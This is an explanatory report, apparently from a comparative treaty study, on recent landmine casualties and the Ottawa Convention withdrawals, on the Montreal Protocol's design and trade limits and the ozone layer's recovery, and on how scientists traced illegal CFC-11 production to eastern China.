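Syria's casualty count rose by 587, about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase, as families returned to mined homes and fields after the fall of President Assad's government in December 2024. Most of the Syrian casualties were victims of weapons that armies and rebels had left behind during the war, so a high count in one year can reflect decisions that commanders took long before. News reports blamed the worldwide rise on Myanmar's civil war, but Myanmar's count fell slightly from 2,029 the year before.

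The number of affected countries may also be rising again. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) lists at least 65 states and other areas. This figure includes places with only suspected mines, so it may not be comparable with the 57 counted a year earlier. MAG also reports that members cleared or released less land in 2025 than in 2024.

### Improvised mines and states outside the treaty

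Improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people in 2024, more than any other type of explosive in the count. Armed groups make them in small workshops from ordinary materials such as farm fertiliser, containers and batteries, so a government that destroys its own stockpile does little to stop their use.

Rebel groups cannot join the treaty. Member states have to prosecute people who lay mines on their territory, but many of these groups operate where the government has lost control. The ICBL's 2026 survey found new mine use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries, and by militias fighting the government in Myanmar. At least 25 members have land contaminated by improvised mines, and some had little or no mined land before these insurgencies began.

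Persuasion has worked with some armed groups. Since 2000 a Swiss organisation, Geneva Call, has invited armed movements to sign their own pledge not to use antipersonnel mines, and dozens have done so. Movements that hope to govern or want foreign support have a reason to sign, but the pledge has less obvious appeal for a jihadist group in the Sahel.

The governments that use antipersonnel mines most heavily are outside the treaty. Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use in the past few years. Landmine Monitor also cites reports that Iran has mined its borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that North Korea has mined its borders with China and South Korea. These four countries are a small share of the states that have never joined. The United States, which also never joined, has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War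 of 1991. Embarrassment probably played a part, but so did a lack of wars in which American commanders wanted static defences.

Members have also been accused of using mines. In July 2025 Thailand said that Cambodian troops had laid new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had been injured. Cambodia denied it. The 2026 survey found evidence of new use there but could not confirm who was responsible. An inspectorate might have settled the matter, but both governments would have had to let it into a border area where their armies had just been fighting.

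### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006, but Russia never did. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that Ukraine was still investigating reports that its own forces had used antipersonnel mines around Izium while Russia occupied the city in 2022. Evidence of Ukrainian use grew in 2024 and 2025, and there are signs on social media that Ukrainian companies and individuals are making mines.

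In November 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines to slow Russian infantry. American officials said the mines run on batteries and become inert within two weeks. That should make them less dangerous to civilians after the war, but the treaty has no exception for mines that expire, so accepting them broke Ukraine's promise not to acquire mines.

Article 20 meant that Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty during the war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension "unlawful under the treaty", and Canada and the UN have also said that the treaty does not permit it.

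Ukraine could not easily argue an unforeseen change of circumstances either. The negotiators of the Ottawa Convention plainly foresaw that a member might be at war, since they wrote a rule for it, and Article 1 applies "under any circumstances". Ukraine's practical argument is stronger than its legal one. It is being asked to do without mines while fighting for its survival against an enemy that uses them freely, and the other members have no means of making Russia stop.

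### Why five European members left

No state had withdrawn from the treaty before 2025. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland's government announced that it intended to leave too. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus.

| Country | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
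| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

Each withdrawing state left legally, following the procedure in Article 20. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined around the same time, so the treaty still has 162 members.

All five governments said they were withdrawing because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made their region more dangerous. Finland has about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia. Its commanders want to slow an invading army long enough for reservists to mobilise, and they do not want to fight without a weapon that the enemy is free to use. They had a recent example in Ukraine, where deep Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the summer of 2023, although a large part of those defences consisted of anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

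Finland also says it will keep its mines in warehouses and lay them only in an emergency. Its army would presumably map them, which should make them easier to clear than mines laid in a civil war. But shelling and a moving front can make even good maps unreliable.

Campaigners reply that civilians would suffer most of the harm. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the ICBL's survey, told Common Dreams (2025) that clearing mined land and helping new victims can take decades and enormous resources. The ICBL's director, Tamar Gabelnick, said in the same report that "turning back is not an option". Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, is also concerned about the wider erosion of international protections for civilians. If democracies with modern armies say that they need antipersonnel mines, other governments will find it easier to say the same.

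The two sides also disagree about how useful the weapon is. The Red Cross studied 26 conflicts and concluded in 1996 that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome and had often injured the soldiers who laid them. The withdrawing states think the war in Ukraine has made that finding out of date. Both views are hard to test because armies nearly always combine these mines with artillery, anti-vehicle mines and now drones. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so a border with Russia does not by itself lead a state to withdraw.

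The rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect during a war may have hastened the departures. Ukraine's neighbours could see from its example that a member that waits until it is invaded remains bound by the treaty. Even a government that only wanted the option of using mines had to give notice at least six months before a war began, and well before that if it wanted time to buy them.

American policy changed at about the same time. In 2014 President Obama had limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's policy and ordered the Pentagon to write a new one without the geographical limit. He could do this by memo because the United States had followed much of the ban voluntarily.

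### Rebuilding what had been destroyed

Finland had more than a million antipersonnel mines when it joined the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed nearly all of them by 2015. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). That is about €100 a mine, far more than the $3 price of the 1990s, but the whole order would cost less than 2 per cent of Finland's annual defence spending.

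The Finnish army wants two types of mine, one triggered by a tripwire and one by pressure. It hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production in Finland by 2028, with the last deliveries in the 2030s. A Finnish colonel said about six Finnish companies could do the work. The government also wants a permanent production line so that it can make more mines quickly in a crisis.

Poland also destroyed about a million mines, finishing in 2016. Poland and Finland now plan to produce millions of mines between them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Lithuania has also announced plans to produce mines.

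Nothing in the treaty could have prevented this. It required members to destroy their mines and stop making more, but not to dismantle the factories. A company that makes grenades or anti-vehicle mines already has most of the necessary skills and equipment. Finland had also lawfully kept more than 12,000 antipersonnel mines for training, so it still had examples for its engineers to study and people who knew how to handle them.

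Destroying the old stock delays a state's return to using mines. Finland announced its withdrawal in April 2025 and will wait about three years for the first Finnish-made mines, and longer for the full million, unless it buys some abroad. A state that had kept its mines in a depot could lay them within days. Destroying Finland's mines also prevented anyone from stealing them, selling them or laying them in a panic for more than a decade. A government willing to pay more or accept a cruder design would face a shorter delay, and an armed group with a workshop faces almost none.

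## The Montreal Protocol and the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals

Finland could plan to make landmines again because several of its companies already had the skills. The chemicals that the Montreal Protocol limits were much more common in everyday life than landmines, but they came from large plants, and about 20 companies owned most of those plants.

The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors developed them as refrigerants in 1928, because the gases then used in refrigerators were poisonous or flammable and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs are neither poisonous nor flammable, and they react with almost nothing. By 1987 the world was making a little over a million tonnes a year. Roughly a quarter went into refrigerators and air conditioners, a quarter into aerosol cans, and a quarter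 into plastic foam for insulation, furniture and packaging. Electronics factories used much of the rest to clean circuit boards.

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. Its sales of them, some $600 million a year, were only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Its customers had more at stake, since the industry valued the American equipment that depended on CFCs at more than $135 billion.

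### What scientists knew in 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

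ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, and a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing. Scientists also kept revising their estimates of the danger. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, then cut the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

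In May 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Two months earlier, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on any chemical.

Scientists now know that chlorine causes the Antarctic ozone hole. In winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica, where thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine that destroys ozone when the sun returns. In September 1987, however, some researchers still blamed changes in the winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile while delegates met in Montreal, and the first results came out two weeks after the signing. The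 negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations, and agreed to cut a valuable product because of predicted ozone loss before anyone had firmly established that the loss had begun.

### What the Protocol required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. The Protocol required only a freeze for halons.

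The limits apply to production and to "consumption", which the treaty defines as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 had a weighted total of 1,400. To halve that total, it could cut whichever uses were cheapest to replace. The formula also made compliance fairly easy to track, because governments could collect figures from a few producers and importers instead of monitoring millions of refrigerators.

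The Montreal Protocol's original 50 percent cut in CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades or centuries in the air and chlorine would have kept building up. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and included a quick way to tighten its limits. The parties can change the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds all parties without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

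| Meeting | CFCs in developed countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Two common solvents added; fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | Halons to end by 1994; limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes |

Developing countries got ten more years for each step, so they had until 2010 to end CFC production. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Americans were using more than a kilogram each.

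China and India still refused to join. They expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators and did not want to pay extra for damage that rich countries had done to the ozone layer. The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the additional cost of switching chemicals, such as replacing factory machinery. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

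The Protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them too. Members also banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards, but decided that customs officers could not enforce the ban. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members.

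The protocol has two main exemptions. The first lets the parties allow production for essential uses, which are those that are necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and have no acceptable alternative. Most of the CFCs they approved went into asthma inhalers, until manufacturers had developed other propellants. The second is for ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, which factories use up in making other products, such as newer refrigerants and many plastics. According to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the feedstock exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape and that production would fall.

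Governments report their own figures under the Protocol each year, and no inspectorate like those of the IAEA and the OPCW checks them. Illegal production of CFC-11 later exposed this weakness. A committee reviews failures to comply and usually offers help first. Russia, for example, could not meet the 1996 deadline, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. In the United States, a heavy tax and the approaching ban made CFCs so expensive in the mid-1990s that dealers smuggled in thousands of tonnes a year for old car air conditioners, much of it disguised as recycled gas.

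### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont fought the early rules on CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer, but it maintained that no such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes and found several promising ones, which it expected to cost a few times as much as CFCs. Around 1980 it largely stopped this work because the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to impose new rules, and without them nobody would choose a more expensive refrigerant.

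DuPont changed its position in two stages. In September 1986 it said it would support an international limit on CFCs, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. American producers had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty, because environmentalists had sued to force the US government to regulate, and rules that applied only in the United States would have favoured foreign competitors. But DuPont still opposed a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, by between 1.7 and 3 per cent since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

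Historians disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Those who think the substitutes came first point out that DuPont knew of workable chemicals years before 1987. It could expect higher profits from them than from CFCs, which were a cheap commodity, and its research gave it a head start. Some European officials suspected at the time that the American government was pushing for CFC cuts to help DuPont.

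Stronger evidence suggests that the treaty came before the substitutes. In 1987 no company was selling HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and nobody had finished testing whether it was toxic. Producers started a joint testing programme within months of the signing, and the first commercial plants opened around 1990. One of the earliest belonged to ICI, a British company whose government had resisted deep cuts, so DuPont's lead cannot have been very large. The economist Eugenie Dugoua later compared CFC substitutes with similar chemicals and found that patents and scientific papers on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987.

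Many users also found alternatives that the CFC producers had not developed. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel, and other electronics firms then changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons or pumps. By one estimate from the Protocol's technical advisers, related fluorine chemicals replaced only about a fifth of the CFCs that would otherwise have been used. The negotiators could therefore agree to a 50 percent cut before substitutes were finished, as long as they believed that substitutes were likely. Once companies had invested in substitutes, a complete ban became much easier to accept.

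The first substitutes had drawbacks. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine and damage ozone somewhat, so the parties later set deadlines for phasing them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, in Rwanda, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047, depending on the country. As of October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and reports that world HFC production peaked in 2023.

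### Why joining came to pay

A country that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost of replacing them, but every country shares the benefit. In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol solved this problem by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out worse than joining once enough others had joined.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Replacing CFCs costs a country 5, and each country that does it brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten act, each gains 10 − 5 = 5, compared with nothing if none act. But a country's own action costs it 5 and brings it only 1, so it is 4 better off not acting, whatever the others do, and if every country reasons this way, none will act.

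Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that each lost trading partner reduces a country's gain by 1, whether or not that country is a member. The table shows one country's gain in each situation.

| Other countries already in | No trade limits: join | No trade limits: stay out | Trade limits: join | Trade limits: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
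| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

In the row for seven others, a country that joins under trade limits gets a benefit of 8, pays 5 for substitutes and loses 2 because it can no longer trade with the two countries still outside, for a net gain of 1. If it stays out, it gets a benefit of 7 but loses 7 because it can no longer trade with the seven members, for a net gain of 0. A country therefore gains by joining once seven others have joined, and after that no country gains by leaving.

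The trade limits also lower the payoff for a country that joins alone, from −4 to −13. The Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so early members knew they would not be bound until most of the market was covered.

Barrett thought the protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible. Such threats often fail because carrying them out hurts the countries that make them. But members had their own reason to impose these restrictions, because under free trade CFC production could have moved to non-members and undone much of the benefit of the members' cuts.

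The threat of trade restrictions helped persuade some countries to follow the Protocol. South Korea was expanding its CFC production, but it joined in 1992, largely because it feared losing export markets for its refrigerators and cars. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the Protocol's limits to avoid the restrictions. Every UN member has now ratified the Protocol.

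The trade limits only partly explain why countries joined the Protocol. A 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and that its benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would exceed the costs by about $3.5 trillion. Even if the United States had acted alone, its net benefit would have been about $1.3 trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from these figures that simple self-interest explains the American position. If the estimates were even roughly right, the United States, the largest consumer of the chemicals, had no reason to free-ride. China and India, which had large home markets and exported few refrigerators, held out until they were offered money. The trade limits probably mattered most for middle-sized exporters such as South Korea. Their effect is hard to measure because so many countries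 joined that members rarely had to use them.

### Chemicals already in refrigerators and foams

The Protocol mostly left the banks of CFCs in old equipment and foam where they were. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) points out that the treaty does not prohibit emissions from these banks.

Banks, the CFCs still held in products and equipment, became more important as CFC use changed. In the 1970s most CFCs escaped almost at once, from spray cans and solvents. As those uses declined, a growing share went into products designed to hold the gas, and in the 1990s up to 90 per cent of new CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into banks. Most of the remaining CFC-11 is in insulating foam, and the CFC-12 is in cooling equipment.

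Nobody knows exactly how much of these chemicals remains in banks, the stocks that have been produced but have not yet escaped into the air. One way to estimate a bank is to subtract total emissions from total production. Researchers calculate emissions from the amount of the chemical in the air and how quickly it breaks down. Both totals can be much larger than the bank, so a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. For example, if factories made 10 million tonnes and 9 million escaped, the bank is 1 million tonnes. If they made 5 per cent more and emissions were the same, the bank is 1.5 million tonnes, which is 50 per cent larger. Lickley and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the real figures for CFC-11. The assumed lifetime of the gas matters as much. If CFC-11 lasts 45 years in the atmosphere, this method implies that the bank was empty by 2010. With newer lifetime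 estimates, which average about 63 years, close to a million tonnes remained.

The other approach is to count equipment and estimate how fast each type leaks. The researchers combined both methods and concluded that the banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than recent international assessments had assumed, partly because companies or governments had under-reported production. If nobody recovers these chemicals, they could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) later found in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* that the gases probably break down sooner than the recommended figures suggest, so these estimates remain unsettled.

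Technicians can pump the gas out of an old refrigerator and destroy it, and some countries require this. Recovering gas from building foam is harder, because demolition crews have to separate the foam from the rest of the building, and much of the gas may escape as they do. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 developing countries inventory the chemicals still held in equipment and foam, known as banks, and plan for their collection and disposal. Some banks are also useful. Airlines kept filling aircraft fire extinguishers with recycled halon after production ended because they had no good replacement.

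A ban on making new AI models would leave published ones in place, just as a ban on producing ozone-depleting chemicals leaves the "bank" of chemicals already held in equipment and products. Unlike a published model, however, the bank shrinks as the chemicals leak out.

### The ozone layer so far

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This figure covers only the production and use that the treaty controls, so it excludes feedstock (substances used to make other chemicals) and banks (substances still held in existing equipment and products). Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined slowly since peaking around 2000, falling about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term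 recovery trend*.

Scientists usually define the ozone layer's recovery as a return to 1980 levels. The 2022 international assessment projected this by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

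The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. A NASA scientist estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

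In 2009 NASA researchers simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the sunlight in cities such as Washington was strong enough to burn skin in about five minutes. The assumption of steady growth is debatable, since some countries would probably have cut CFCs anyway, but even much slower growth would have done serious damage.

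The ozone layer's recovery is taking longer than scientists once expected. In 2006 they thought the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone would return to their 1980 level by 2049, and by 2022 they had revised the date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to better models and partly to emissions, including lawful emissions from feedstock and old equipment.

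The feedstock exemption now looks like a serious mistake. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and Reimann and colleagues put typical losses at 3.6 per cent of production. If both figures applied to all feedstocks, emissions would be about 19 times what the original assumptions implied for use in 2000. Reimann and colleagues calculate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery by another seven years (range 6 to 11), and the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* now puts recovery at around 2073. The parties could still reduce these losses by requiring better-sealed equipment or limiting the exemption, because feedstock, unlike the gas in old foam, is still inside factories that governments can regulate.

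## The secret production of CFC-11 and how it was found

Leaks from feedstock are lawful, but making CFC-11 for insulating foam has been illegal everywhere since 2010. Factories, many of them probably in China, were still making it after governments reported that production had stopped. The Protocol has no inspectors, and scientists measuring clean air thousands of kilometres away found the first sign of the cheating.

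### Working out emissions from the air

CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and winds spread it through the whole atmosphere. NOAA and its partners fill pairs of flasks with air at 12 remote sites about once a week and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. In 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or some 5.3 million tonnes in total.

Nature removes about 2 per cent of the gas each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). If nobody released any more, the concentration would fall at that rate. It falls more slowly because new emissions replace part of what disappears:

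emissions = amount destroyed − net fall in the amount in the air

The amount destroyed depends on the lifetime of the gas, which is the average time a molecule lasts. A lifetime of 57.5 years means that 1/57.5 of the gas, or 1.74 per cent, disappears each year. The table shows a simplified calculation with rounded figures.

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount in the air | 5,700,000 tonnes | 5,300,000 tonnes |
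| Destroyed each year (1.74 per cent) | 99,000 tonnes | 92,000 tonnes |
| Net fall each year | 0.85 per cent, or 48,000 tonnes | 0.5 per cent, or 26,000 tonnes |
| Emissions each year | 51,000 tonnes | 66,000 tonnes |

Annual emissions therefore rose by about 15,000 tonnes. The least certain number in this calculation is CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere, which is likely between 43 and 67 years. The estimate of annual emissions for 2002–2012 is 84,000 tonnes with the shortest lifetime and 37,000 with the longest. But the estimated rise stays between about 13,000 and 16,000 tonnes, because an error in the lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction by nearly the same amount, so scientists could be confident that emissions had risen without knowing their exact level.

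Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower air of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, with air moving between them at fixed rates. They calculated the emissions needed to reproduce their measurements and got 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (one standard deviation). The bank of CFC-11 in old foam was shrinking and should have leaked less each year, so even steady emissions would have been a little odd.

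### Ruling out innocent explanations

The slowdown could have been partly due to the weather. If winds carry less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, less of it breaks down, and the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even if emissions haven't risen. Montzka had raised this possibility in the title of his 2016 conference presentations on the uneven decline. The team tested it by running three-dimensional models with records of the actual winds. They concluded that changes in air circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

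The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also suggested new emissions. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a gas that factories are still releasing is slightly more concentrated there. After 2012 the difference grew by 50 per cent. Other long-lived gases showed no change as large, and the models could not reproduce the increase in the CFC-11 difference with constant emissions.

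Old foam was an unlikely source of the increase. To explain the measurements, the CFC-11 still in the foam would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolition should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which had put most of the early CFC-11 into their buildings, but American emissions were falling.

Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii showed roughly where the emissions came from. From 2013, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 was also high in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, a pattern absent in earlier years. Montzka and colleagues used weather data to trace the air back to eastern Asia and concluded that somebody there was probably making new CFC-11. They could not tell which country it came from because Hawaii was too far away.

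### Undercover among the foam makers

Foam makers use CFC-11 as a blowing agent, a gas that puffs up liquid plastic as it sets and then stays in the bubbles as insulation. Within two months of the scientific paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had sent researchers posing as buyers to Chinese producers and traders. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, according to EIA's *Blowing it* (2018). They preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam.

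Company executives told the investigators that most of the industry did the same. This claim is less reliable than their admissions about their own companies, because the eighteen companies were not a random sample and a company that breaks the law has a reason to say that everyone else does too. That November, EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reported that an independent laboratory had found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

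A small business could enter this trade fairly easily. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, both ordinary industrial chemicals, by a process dating from the 1930s. A builder who buys an insulation panel cannot tell which gas its foam contains.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Two monitoring stations happened to be downwind of China's industrial east, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both measure the air many times a day, so they can detect individual plumes of pollution. They record the background concentration when the wind comes off the open ocean, and the concentration jumps when the wind blows from a region with factories.

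In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea used weather models to work out where the air in each plume had been. They then calculated the pattern of emissions that best matched the jumps. The researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

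That was roughly half of the global rise. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the Protocol's scientific advisers, later put the share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40. The range is wide because the regional and global increases are both uncertain, and dividing one by the other combines their errors. The stations detect emissions from only the part of China where about 35 per cent of its people live. The rest of the gas could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country, and nobody has established which.

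University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that the study's air measurements could not show which industry was responsible. The case against the foam makers depended on combining those measurements with EIA's interviews and samples.

Emissions of two related gases strengthened the evidence that factories in eastern China were making CFC-11, not just using it. Carbon tetrachloride escapes during production, and the same process usually yields some CFC-12. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013. Carbon tetrachloride emissions there rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then returned to their earlier level.

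### China's response and the fall in emissions

China inspected its foam industry in 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal production sites. EIA reported that China's plastics industry association had called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents. But China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 finding that so much of the gas came from the country's east, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The ministry still agreed to set up its own monitoring network and raise penalties for illegal production.

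The inspectors found only small amounts of CFC-11, far too little to explain the emissions. Either they missed most of the producers or the producers had already shut down. Air measurements suggest that production did fall steeply. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. By early 2020 the atmospheric concentration was falling by 1 per cent a year, faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s.

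The Korean and Japanese stations recorded a matching fall. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average and back to the level before the cheating began. This drop accounts for about 60 per cent of the global decline, so emissions must also have fallen elsewhere. The drop came before the pandemic, so the pandemic did not cause it.

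Enforcement probably explains much of the fall, but emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 in eastern China declined one or two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests that some production had already stopped in 2017, before the scientists published their discovery. Foam makers may have kept using stored CFC-11 for a while afterwards.

### How much was made, and what it did to the ozone layer

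Emissions are lower than production because most of the gas stays in the foam. If a quarter of the CFC-11 escapes during production and foam-blowing, each extra tonne in the air implies four tonnes of production. The true fraction is uncertain, and Montzka and colleagues estimated secret production at between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. This may have been comparable to developing countries' legal production at its peak in the late 1990s, when together they reported making less than 50,000 tonnes a year.

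The illegal foam probably added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of CFC-11, but the damage to the ozone layer should be small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that unexpected emissions up to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, and calculated that these would delay ozone recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. Those figures do not include later leaks from the illegal foam. The delay would have been much longer if production had continued.

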